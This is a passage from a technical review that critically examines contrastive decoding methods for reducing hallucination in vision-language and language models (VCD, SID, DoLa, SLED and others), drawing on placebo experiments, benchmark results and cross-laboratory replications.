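| Noisy image | 0.2 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Contrast with α at 1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 62% |

The contrast doubles each normal logit and subtracts the noisy one. "Yes" gets 2 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 and "no" gets 2 × 1.6 − 1.9 = 1.3, so the answer flips from "no" to "yes" because noise made the model more inclined to say "no". The same logits would give the same result whether or not there is a chair, so the contrast corrects an omission if there is one and creates a hallucination if there isn't.

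VCD's developers expected noise to make the model name objects that usually appear in such scenes. Yin and colleagues checked this by taking answers from the weakened pass alone, using LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the random POPE questions about COCO photographs. With the normal image, the model answered "yes" to 39.2% of the questions and was 87.1% accurate. With the noisy image, it answered "yes" to 28.2% and was 76.7% accurate. SID's weakened pass produced even fewer "yes" answers, 23.6%. Most of the weakened model's errors came from overlooking objects, and few came from inventing them.

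In one of their examples, the model had to count the uncut fruits in a picture. The unaltered model wrongly answered four. As noise made more of the fruit unrecognisable, the answer fell to three, then two, then zero. VCD still answered four. Yin and colleagues argue that the model had failed to connect the word "uncut" with what was in the picture, a kind of error that noise does not reveal.

With greedy decoding, VCD raised accuracy on the random COCO questions from 87.1% to 88.6%, and the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. On the adversarial questions about GQA, another collection of photographs, it lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0% and raised the share of "yes" answers from 54.0% to 63.3%. Since half of the right answers are "yes", the unaltered model answered "yes" too rarely on the first set and too often on the second. Increasing the share of "yes" answers therefore helped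 on the COCO questions and hurt on the GQA ones.

### Placebos that only favour "yes"

Yin and colleagues then built two methods that only push the model toward answering "yes". One adds the sentence "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives the results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding on COCO. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and the share of "yes" answers.

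| Questions and method | Accuracy | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when the object is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unaltered | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| Random, VCD | 88.6% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| Random, added sentence | 87.6% | 77.8% | 2.6% |
| Random, close calls to "yes" | 89.6% | 83.8% | 4.6% |
| Adversarial, unaltered | 83.6% | 76.2% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial, VCD | 81.9% | 85.0% | 21.2% |
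| Adversarial, added sentence | 83.7% | 77.7% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial, close calls to "yes" | 83.6% | 83.7% | 16.5% |

On the random questions, VCD improved accuracy but made the model say that absent objects were present almost four times as often. Its developers' results for LLaVA-1.5 showed the same trade-off. The close-call rule raised accuracy by a point more than VCD did, with fewer of these false "yes" answers. With the 13B version of LLaVA, both placebos again beat VCD on these questions, with accuracies of 90.2% and 90.0% compared with 89.2%.

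The close-call rule scored lower than VCD on the adversarial GQA questions, with 76.4% against 78.0% for the 7B model and 75.9% against 81.2% for the 13B model. In the 13B test, the rule answered "yes" 68.3% of the time, against 56.8% for VCD, so it pushed the model toward "yes" more strongly than VCD did. A stricter comparison would set the rule's threshold so that both methods answered "yes" equally often. Still, the placebos show that a push toward "yes" is enough to match VCD's gains on COCO.

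VCD and SID also did worse than greedy decoding on MME, the broader benchmark that Woodpecker's developers used. On its perception questions, the model scored 1,475 with greedy decoding, 1,390 with VCD and 1,396 with SID. Yin and colleagues explain that the model didn't lean toward "no" on MME, so the push toward "yes" had no bias to correct.

### The cut-off without the contrast

Many of the published gains are over a sampling baseline, where the plausibility cut-off matters. In an example from *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, LLaVA-v1.5-7B is asked whether there is a cell phone in an image that contains none. It gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling answers wrongly about nine times in 100. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth of the top probability, or 9.12%. This excludes "yes", so the model always answers "no".

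The cut-off removes the wrong answer only when the model is already very sure. If "no" had 80% and "yes" 20%, both would pass the cut-off, and sampling would still give the wrong answer, "yes", one time in five. Yin and colleagues measured the cut-off's effect by adding it to ordinary sampling without the contrast. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

| Questions | Sampling | Sampling with cut-off | Sampling with VCD | Greedy, unaltered |
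|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.6% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 87.1% |
| COCO, adversarial | 80.2% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| GQA, random | 83.8% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

Yin and colleagues claim that the cut-off accounts for nearly all of the gains and adds about 2.5% on GQA by itself, but their results show a smaller effect. The cut-off alone added 1.2 to 1.6 points on GQA, and VCD beat it in all nine combinations of model and difficulty. On the random questions, VCD's lead was 0.6 to 1.2 points. Depending on the combination, the cut-off produced between about half and nine-tenths of VCD's gain. For the 7B model, the cut-off closed only about half of the gap between sampling and greedy search on COCO, and less than a third on GQA.

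Two effects could plausibly explain the rest of VCD's gain, and neither involves finding hallucinations. First, VCD still pushes the model toward "yes". On the random GQA questions, it raised the 7B model's share of "yes" answers from 45.6% to 52.5%, while the cut-off alone left it at 45.1%. Second, VCD sharpens the distribution, which could turn a split of 80 to 20 into 94 to 6. The placebo copied only the cut-off, so a more complete control would keep the cut-off and imitate the sharpening by sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

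On GQA, the 7B model still scored 2.8 to 5.3 points lower when sampling with VCD than with greedy decoding. Switching off sampling would have reduced errors on those questions more than adding VCD did, and it requires no extra computation.

In all six comparisons for the 7B model on COCO and A-OKVQA, a third collection, instruction contrastive decoding matches the cut-off alone to the last published digit in accuracy, F1 and share of "yes" answers. Separate sampled runs are unlikely to agree so exactly. Either the contrast changed almost no answers and both runs used the same random numbers, or one set of figures was copied from the other. On GQA the two sets differ slightly.

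### Reading the push layer by layer

A score cannot show whether the contrast distinguishes real objects from hallucinated ones, so Bendre and colleagues measured how much the contrast pushes the answer toward "yes". They gave LLaVA-v1.5-7B 9,000 COCO questions from POPE, using greedy decoding. At each layer, in both the normal pass and the weakened pass, they converted the model's internal state into logits, as DoLa does, and subtracted the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes". The difference between the results for the two passes is the size of the push.

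They then took the roughly 3,700 questions that the model had answered "yes". About 260 of those answers were hallucinations, because the object was absent. A useful contrast would push these answers toward "no" and leave the correct ones alone. To test this, the team calculated an AUC, which is the probability that the contrast pushes a randomly chosen hallucinated "yes" further toward "no" than a randomly chosen correct "yes". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

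| Method | AUC at the output | Average push on hallucinated "yes" | Average push on correct "yes" | Hallucinations pushed further toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

For VCD, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.55, so its push had no detectable relation to hallucination. The model's internal states did contain the relevant information. By layer 8 of 32, simple classifiers reading those states could detect whether the object was present (AUC 0.96), and by layer 12 they could detect whether the model was hallucinating (AUC 0.97). VCD's average push on hallucinations was close to zero over those layers. It peaked at +17.9 in layer 19, and later layers undid most of it. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that this timing proves little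 by itself, because a late push could still be based on that information.

Part of the explanation is that the weakened pass still contains information about which objects are in the image. Its answers alone separated present from absent objects with an AUC of 0.78 for VCD, 0.80 for SID and 0.94 for instruction contrastive decoding, which leaves the image intact. Subtracting one pass from the other cancels the information about the object that both share.

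To confirm that the test could detect a useful push, the team built an artificial one from the classifier's estimates. This push lowered "yes" most where the object was probably absent, and it reached an AUC of about 0.89.

The claim that the push is unrelated to hallucination fits VCD, but for the other two methods the push predicts hallucination clearly better than chance. Bendre and colleagues discount this because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the push for either method. That figure is low partly because only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations, and a rare group can't account for much variation. If the groups were equally large and the pushes roughly normally distributed, SID's AUC would correspond to hallucination explaining about 11% of the variation.

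The size of the effect is a better argument. Instruction contrastive decoding's effect on the two groups differed by only 0.11, while "yes" typically led "no" by 3.16, so that difference could change very few answers. SID's difference of 1.5 is not negligible, but SID makes both hallucinated and correct "yes" answers more likely, the correct ones by more. On a yes-or-no question, that alone removes no hallucinations, though it could help if developers also shifted all answers toward "no" by a fixed amount.

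### One number for every question

The simplest placebo is a constant, which carries no information about the image. Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with a single number that raised the "yes" score equally for every question. With the best constant, +0.84, accuracy was 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for unaltered greedy decoding. SID reached 85.89%, and VCD and instruction contrastive decoding both reached 85.04%.

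The team picked that constant using the test questions, which inflates its accuracy. They also ran a fairer test that replaced each method's varying push with its average, which can be computed without knowing the right answers. VCD's accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48% and SID's from 85.89% to 86.43%, while instruction contrastive decoding's fell by 0.11 points. So VCD was about 1.4 points less accurate when it tailored the push to each question than when it gave every question the same push.

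The same figures contradict one detail of the critics' account, Bendre and colleagues' description of VCD's effect as a uniform shift. VCD's average push toward "yes" was +1.23 over all questions but about +3.6 where the model had already answered "yes", so it must have been about −0.4 over the rest. VCD therefore favoured "yes" overall and also strengthened the answer the model already preferred. This strengthening matters only under sampling, where it is another reason VCD can beat the cut-off alone without detecting any errors.

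The layer analysis and the experiment with the constant used one benchmark and one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023. The caption tests included newer models.

### Captions with the contrast removed

For captions, Bendre and colleagues asked three open models to describe 500 photographs in detail. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, date from 2025. The table shows CHAIR-S in percent (lower is better), with β at 0.1 wherever the cut-off applies.

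| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest score for all three models. For the two newer models, the cut-off alone came close to greedy decoding and beat both contrastive methods by several points. For LLaVA, SID beat the cut-off alone by eight captions out of 500. Bendre and colleagues extend their conclusion about captions to instruction contrastive decoding, but this comparison does not include that method.

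All the contrastive runs in the table used sampling, so they do not show what the contrast would add to greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues tested that combination on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Both methods made the captions worse, raising CHAIR-S from 21.6% with greedy decoding alone to 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID.

The two teams report very different figures for plain greedy decoding, 21.6% and 50.0%, although they used the same model and measure. The likely reason is caption length. Bendre and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions and allowed up to 1,024 tokens. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* gives neither its caption prompt nor a length limit, but its captions were probably short. Its 21.6% is close to what OPERA's developers measured for LLaVA-1.5 with a limit of 64 tokens, and less than half their figure for 512. The two teams' figures are not comparable, but in both experiments VCD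 produced more captions with hallucinations than greedy decoding did.

Neither team reports object recall for these captions, so greedy decoding might lead partly because it mentions fewer objects. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended questions about images, a language model judge rated LLaVA's answers at 62.1 with greedy decoding, 56.7 with the cut-off alone and 56.1 with ordinary sampling. The newer models showed the same order. These ratings give some reassurance, because the judge would probably have rated greedy answers lower if they left out much useful content.

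### Random noise in place of the contrast

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random numbers when LLaVA generated captions. They drew the numbers from a bell curve with the same average and spread as VCD's adjustments, kept the cut-off, and averaged three runs. CHAIR-S was 51.4% with the noise and 57.2% with VCD. In the same test for SID, it was 51.5% with matching noise and 51.8% with SID itself.

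Noise did as well as SID and much better than VCD, which suggests that VCD's adjustments were harmful in this test. But the noise imitating VCD also beat the cut-off alone, which scored 53.4%. Random numbers can't identify hallucinated objects, so a difference of two points in this experiment is probably chance, and so is SID's lead of 1.6 points over the cut-off.

The team then found that, among the objects the models named, every method raised the logits of hallucinated ones more often than it lowered them. This count is biased against the methods, because if the contrast lowers the logit of a hallucinated object enough, the model never writes the word and the success isn't counted.

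A wider count in the preprint's appendix includes the ten leading candidates at every step, which largely avoids the problem. SID looks better by this measure. With LLaVA, it raised 59% of the real objects and lowered 61% of the hallucinated ones. The table shows the average adjustment to the logits.

| Model | VCD, real objects | VCD, hallucinated objects | SID, real objects | SID, hallucinated objects |
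|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.51 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.33 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| InternVL3-8B | −0.03 | −0.02 | 1.08 | 0.43 |

Bendre and colleagues stress that most methods move the logits of real and hallucinated objects in the same direction. But adding the same number to two words' logits leaves their relative probability unchanged, so only the difference between the adjustments affects the choice between them. VCD adjusted the two groups almost equally. SID's adjustments favoured real objects with all three models, so the conclusion that the contrast carries no information about hallucination is too strong for SID. Even so, SID's captions did not have a lower hallucination rate than those from greedy decoding.

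### Measuring which object the contrast favours

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, turned this idea into a benchmark. They chose 2,000 COCO photographs and gave the model five objects to choose from in each. In the main version, one object is really in the picture and four are not. The wrong options include objects that often appear in similar scenes. The team recorded the logits from both passes before any cut-off and calculated

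margin = (normal − weakened logit of the real object) − (normal − weakened logit of the absent object)

The margin is an average over the four absent objects, and a positive margin means the contrast favours the real object. Every answer is an object name at the same point in the text, so neither a bias toward answering "yes" nor the earlier wording of a caption can affect the result.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B include AvisC, a method that uses attention to decide which parts of the image to alter in the weakened pass.

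| Method | Margin positive | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% |

VCD fails again because its contrast pushed the model toward the wrong answer on most questions. The results for the other methods contradict the general claim that contrasts are uninformative. Tripling the strength of the contrast raised accuracy to 87.2% with AvisC and 83.2% with instruction contrastive decoding, but lowered it to 77.2% with SID and 63.3% with VCD. A stronger contrast amplifies a method's wrong shifts as well as its correct ones.

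These gains need their own placebo test. Suppose the normal pass gives the real object a logit of 3 and an absent one a logit of 1, and a blank weakened pass gives both 0. The margin is +2, but the blank pass contributed nothing. The contrast only enlarged a lead that the real object already had. The accuracies in *CONCOR* come from sampling, where enlarging a lead raises the score. Greedy decoding, or sampling at a lower temperature, would show how much of the improvement remains.

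The same doubt applies to AvisC's results on POPE. AvisC raised correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. A constant push toward "yes" or "no" cannot improve both, but reducing randomness can. When Yin and colleagues switched from sampling to greedy decoding on the random COCO questions, correct "yes" answers rose from 73% to 76% and false ones fell from 6% to 2%.

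The direction of a contrast also depends on the model. With InstructBLIP, instruction contrastive decoding favoured the absent objects on average and lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7% for the 7B version and from 21.8% to 12.8% for the 13B version. But SID and AvisC improved accuracy with all four models in the study.

Chen and colleagues also found that all five contrastive methods they checked produced captions with more adjectives, numbers and other descriptive words. To test whether such words matter, they gave the model caption openings with extra descriptive detail but no extra objects. CHAIR-S for continuations of equal length rose from 20.0% to 31.7%. Contrast may therefore increase hallucination by making the text more descriptive, even where it doesn't directly affect which objects the model names.

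### A weakened pass that learns from hallucinations

One reply to the critics is that noise was a poor choice and that a better weakened pass would work. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, which appeared at the same conference as *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small component translates image features into a form that the language model can read. The team trained a copy of this component on answers containing hallucinations, so that it would lead the model to make similar mistakes, and used the copy for the weakened pass. For one photograph, the trained pass suggested a motorcycle and people, which were plausible but not in the picture.

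Their results support the critics of VCD. On the adversarial questions, which are the hardest, it lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 80.9%. The learned pass avoided that loss but gained little, reaching 83.7% when trained on a dataset called BPO. The published accuracy and F1 imply that it detected more objects but also hallucinated more, with correct "yes" answers rising from 76% to 79% and false ones from about 9% to 11%. On the random questions, false "yes" answers stayed at about 3%.

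Chen and colleagues ran one comparison that comes close to a placebo, in which they took the weakened pass from a different image, chosen at random. That pass reflects what the model tends to say about pictures in general but contains no information about the picture in question. They did not test a constant shift in their main experiments.

| Weakened pass | POPE accuracy | MM-Vet | HallusionBench |
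|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 23.7 | 39.2 |
| Noisy image | 85.7% | 24.4 | 39.0 |
| Random other image | 86.1% | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| Learned from hallucinations | 86.3% | 29.4 | 40.2 |

The study labels these POPE results as adversarial, but the figures match its results for the popular questions. On that test, a random image produced more than 90% of the gain from the learned pass. The difference between them was 0.12 points, or about four questions in 3,000. The learned pass has a clearer advantage on the other two benchmarks, MM-Vet, which contains open questions about images, and HallusionBench, which contains questions designed to mislead. The gain of nearly six points on MM-Vet is the best evidence that learning from real hallucinations adds something. However, the learned pass required extra training, so the method loses some of the convenience of a decoding tweak.

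### Adding a pass with clearer evidence

Two methods from 2026 combine a weakened pass with a strengthened one. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Jiang, An and colleagues (2026) use a separate vision-language model to find the part of the image that matters for a question. They amplify that region in one pass and add noise to it in another, then add the logits of the first and subtract those of the second. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the adversarial questions rose from 78.5% to 84.0%. The strengthened pass alone reached 83.1% and the weakened pass alone 82.2%.

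The baseline makes these gains hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues call it greedy decoding, but its score of 78.5% is closer to the 80.2% that Yin and colleagues measured on COCO with sampling than to the 83.6% they measured with greedy decoding. If both papers used the same questions, the method's lead over a standard greedy baseline would be about 0.4 points instead of 5.5. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The baseline's precision and recall on the random questions imply an accuracy of about 90%, but the table lists 83.0%.

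In captions, the method lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-S from 51% to 46% and InstructBLIP's from 58% to 42%. VCD made no difference for LLaVA and was one point worse for InstructBLIP. A push toward "yes" cannot explain improvements in captions, but a change in sampling might. The main experiments cannot rule this out because they include no run with the cut-off alone.

Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, create their weakened pass by pasting an absurd object into the background, such as a fire truck in an underwater scene. They also identify the image features that stay stable after this change and reward words that these features support. With LLaVA-1.5, the full method lowered CHAIR-S from 48.3% to 40.4%. Rewarding stable features alone lowered it to 42.8%, and subtracting the weakened pass alone lowered it to 45.2%, so most of the improvement did not require the contrast.

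Their caption results for VCD also disagree with the critics'. VCD had a lower CHAIR-S than greedy decoding with three of the four models, and with InstructBLIP it reduced the score from 50.9% to 43.2%. The critics did not test InstructBLIP's captions, but the two sides report opposite effects for LLaVA-1.5.

On the adversarial POPE questions, the method raised LLaVA's accuracy from 80.1% to 84.7%. Xiao and colleagues say that it does not simply produce more "no" answers, but their accuracy and F1 figures imply a large shift toward "no". By these figures, the rate of "yes" answers fell from about 24% to 3.5% when the object was absent, from about 84% to 73% when it was present, and from 54% to 38% overall. VCD shifts answers in the opposite direction. Here too, a comparison with a constant would show how much of the gain comes from moving the threshold, but the main experiments do not include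 one. The reported 84.65% is also the highest value in the team's search over different settings, which suggests that they chose the settings on the test questions, as Bendre and colleagues did with their best constant.

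## Re-runs by other research teams and use in products

Most of the placebo experiments tested methods for images. For text, a less direct check comes from competitors. Researchers who propose a new decoding method usually run older ones for comparison, and four such studies include DoLa, which contrasts a model's final layer with an early one. Two of the four also include SLED, which adjusts the scores according to how they change across the layers. Each study introduces a method of its own:

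- Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, train a small network to decide at each token whether to apply DoLa's contrast. They call the method ActLCD.
- Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, create the weakened pass by skipping several of the model's middle layers.
- Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, keep DoLa's formula but use attention to choose the early layer.
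- Ryu and colleagues developed DESCAPE, which penalises tokens that depend unusually strongly on one group of layers.

All four teams used open models from 2023 and 2024, although two of the studies appeared in 2026. None tested a reasoning model.

### DoLa, SLED and Self-Refine side by side

Ryu and colleagues also ran Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, so their results cover all three methods on the same models. The TruthfulQA scores below combine truthfulness and informativeness. FreshQA is a set of factual questions, and under its strict scoring, an answer counts only if it is correct and contains no outdated or invented details. Higher scores are better.

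| Model and test | Greedy | DoLa | SLED | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.4 | 39.3 | 42.5 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FreshQA | 30.0 | 16.8 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biographies (FActScore) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions (F1) | 25.2 | 21.6 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, TruthfulQA | 41.6 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, FreshQA | 26.3 | 26.0 | 20.5 | 26.5 |
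| Mistral-7B v0.3, biographies (FActScore) | 47.0 | 45.6 | 45.0 | 47.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, Natural Questions (F1) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 39.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FreshQA | 24.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biographies (FActScore) | 40.7 | 28.6 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions (F1) | 22.9 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 |

DoLa scored below greedy decoding in ten of these twelve comparisons, and SLED did so in nine. Self-Refine scored above greedy decoding in eight, despite its losses on Natural Questions. DoLa's effect depends heavily on the model. It changed Mistral's scores by no more than 1.4 points but cut Qwen's FActScore by 12 points and Llama's FreshQA score by 13.

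FreshQA also has a more lenient score, which allows minor errors if the main answer is correct. For Llama, this score fell by 7.8 points with DoLa and 5.5 with SLED, much less than the strict score did. So part of the strict score's drop came from false details that the model added to correct main answers.

The losses on Natural Questions are harder to interpret because F1 penalises long answers. When Ryu and colleagues told the models to reply with only a name or short phrase, F1 on the two short-answer tests rose by 2 to 15 points. A decoding method that makes answers wordier can therefore lose several points without making any factual errors.

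### The same method and model in three laboratories

Three of the teams ran DoLa on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3. The last column shows the change in the combined score, in percentage points.

| Model and team | Truthful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Zhang and colleagues | 42.0 → 46.8% | 66.6 → 87.2% | +12.8 |
| Llama, Yu and colleagues | 88.9 → 79.1% | 42.0 → 66.5% | +15.2 |
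| Llama, Ryu and colleagues | 62.9 → 57.2% | 69.9 → 65.0% | −5.1 |
| Mistral, Zhang and colleagues | 58.4 → 66.2% | 64.9 → 78.2% | +13.9 |
| Mistral, Yu and colleagues | 78.2 → 78.1% | 76.5 → 91.1% | +11.4 |
| Mistral, Ryu and colleagues | 66.3 → 65.9% | 62.3 → 65.5% | +1.4 |

With plain greedy decoding, Llama's truthfulness ranges from 42% to 89% depending on the laboratory, a far bigger difference than DoLa makes in any of them. Yu and colleagues used specially trained Llama 2 models to judge the answers, while the other two teams used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues also list their Llama without the "Instruct" label that marks the version trained to follow instructions. These differences may explain part of the gap in absolute scores. But DoLa also made Llama more truthful in one laboratory and less truthful in the other two.

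Yu and colleagues' results show how misleading the combined score can be. They prompted the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With DoLa, Llama gave more informative answers, and the combined score rose from 37% to 53%. But answers containing a falsehood also rose, from 88 to 165 out of 790. If all of these false answers counted as informative, the proportion of informative answers that were true fell from about 73% to 69%. In the original DoLa experiments, LLaMA-33B also made more errors with DoLa, but a higher proportion of its informative answers were true.

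All three teams found that DoLa made Mistral more informative. Only one of them found that it made Mistral more truthful.

### Missing facts and weaker reasoning

Zhang and colleagues tested DoLa and SLED on five models. DoLa raised the combined TruthfulQA score of four models and lowered GLM-4's by 7.6 points. SLED raised no model's score by more than 1.3 points and lowered GLM-4's by 14. The researchers also used LongFact, which requires long factual answers, StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows changes from greedy decoding in percentage points. The LongFact figures are for recall, which measures how many true facts the answers contain.

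| Model | LongFact recall, DoLa | LongFact recall, SLED | StrategyQA, DoLa | StrategyQA, SLED | GSM8K, DoLa | GSM8K, SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8.7 | −13.4 | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | +2.6 | −7.6 | −2.2 | +0.9 | −3.1 | +0.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | −2.7 | −0.2 | −2.5 | −0.1 | −2.1 | +0.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +3.4 | −2.0 | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +0.2 | −1.4 | +1.0 | +0.2 | −4.2 | −1.4 |

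SLED reduced recall with every model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a tendency to stop early. Based on the published averages, Llama's long answers contained about 118 true facts and 21 false ones with greedy decoding, and about 101 true facts and 19 false ones with SLED. Deleting the same number of facts at random would have removed about three false ones, slightly more than SLED did. DoLa's answers contained about 107 true facts and 19 false ones, which is hardly better than random deletion would have produced. The team evaluated only 120 prompts, so the smaller differences in these two columns may be due to chance.

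DoLa lowered the mathematics score of four of the five models. Yu and colleagues also found that it lowered Mistral's scores, by 2.8 points on StrategyQA and 1.1 points on mathematics. With DoLa, Mistral solved 14 fewer of the 1,319 mathematics problems in their test and 27 fewer in the other team's. For Llama-3.1-8B, both teams found that DoLa barely changed the mathematics score, but one reports a gain of 1.4 points on StrategyQA and the other a loss of 2.

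In one math problem about how many toys a dog shelter needs, the model using DoLa misread the number of toys at the start and based the rest of its calculation on that mistake. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applying the contrast constantly makes a model "overthink" simple words that it only needs to repeat from the question. They tried applying it only when the model was confident, but with Llama this simple rule scored lower on StrategyQA than greedy decoding.

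### Better results on multiple-choice tests

DoLa does much better in the study by Sakai and colleagues, which uses only multiple-choice tests. On TruthfulQA, DoLa made the top-scoring option true more often for all ten models, by 1.6 to 9.3 points. LLaMA-33B gained 1.6 points here, although it had lost 1.2 in the tests by DoLa's developers.

On FACTOR, where a model has to pick the true continuation of a passage, DoLa raised the scores of eight of the ten models on encyclopedia texts. The exceptions were LLaMA-65B, which lost 1.7 points, and Gemma-2-2B, whose accuracy fell from 52.4% to 40.4% on encyclopedia texts and from 67.7% to 46.5% on news texts. DoLa's developers had attributed a similar failure with GPT-2 Medium to the model's small size, but DoLa raised the encyclopedia scores of Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, which are about as small as Gemma-2-2B, by 3.9 and 5.1 points. The three attention-based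 rules for choosing a layer also lowered Gemma-2-2B's scores, so a better choice among its early layers did not solve the problem.

Training to follow instructions may matter more than size. Most of the models in this study had no such training. The base version of Mistral-7B gained 4.3 points on the strict TruthfulQA measure, while the instruction-trained version that Yu and colleagues used lost 2.8. Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.0 points in the first study, and its Instruct version gained 0.1 in the second. The teams used different releases of Mistral, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, DoLa helps least with instruction-trained models, which are the kind people talk to.

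### An early layer with almost nothing to subtract

Yu and colleagues examined the early-layer predictions that DoLa subtracts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,000 trivia questions and measured the entropy of its predictions, which averaged 1.37 at the final layer and 11.75 at the early layer DoLa chose. A uniform distribution over the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76. On average, the early layer's top 25 tokens included fewer than one of the final layer's top 25.

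Because the prediction DoLa subtracts is spread so evenly across tokens, DoLa should pick nearly the same tokens as greedy decoding on such questions. This fits the trivia results, where the share of exactly correct answers rose only from 67.0% to 67.3%.

This explanation does not fit the large changes on TruthfulQA, which may have another cause. Yu and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.2, following DoLa's developers, and do not say whether the greedy baseline had it too. Many programs apply this penalty to words in the prompt as well as words the model has written. The TruthfulQA prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment", so a penalty applied this way would make that reply less likely and the answers more informative, regardless of what the early layer contained. Running greedy decoding with and without the penalty would show whether it caused the changes.

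An early layer that gives every token the same tiny probability could also inflate multiple-choice scores. DoLa's developers scored each option by summing the contrast over its tokens, and they left out the final softmax. Subtracting the logarithm of that tiny probability adds about 11.8 points per token for Llama 3.1. An option with ten tokens then gets a bonus of 118 and one with eight gets 94, so the longer option will often win regardless of its content. This would raise the score on any question where the true option is longer. Ranking the options by length alone would show how much of the gain this effect can explain.

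Two teams also found that DoLa, which can choose a different early layer for each token, usually chooses the same one. Yu and colleagues found that with Llama-3.1-8B it consistently picked the lowest layer they allowed, which was layer 16 or layer 0 depending on the setting. Sakai and colleagues report that with LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA it picked layer 16, again the lowest allowed, in over 80% of cases.

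### How far to trust competitors

These researchers benefit if the older methods look weak. They know their own method well and have usually spent more time tuning it, so a rival method can score lower without any dishonesty. When Yu and colleagues tuned DoLa for the mathematics problems, it gained 0.4 points over greedy decoding with Llama-3.2-3B, but it lost 1.4 points with settings carried over from another test.

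Code is another source of error. Zhang and colleagues had to update SLED's official code to work with newer models. Wu and colleagues had not released code for END, their method that rewards tokens whose probability rises sharply through the upper layers, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. When Ryu and colleagues ran END on Mistral, Mistral's FActScore dropped from 47.0 to 21.6. A drop that large could mean that END fails on this model or that something went wrong in the new setup.

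The measured gain from a method can depend heavily on who tests it. In its inventors' tests, ActLCD raised the combined TruthfulQA score by 19.8 points with Mistral and 16.8 with Llama. Ryu and colleagues measured gains of only 1.5 points with Mistral and 0.7 with Llama.

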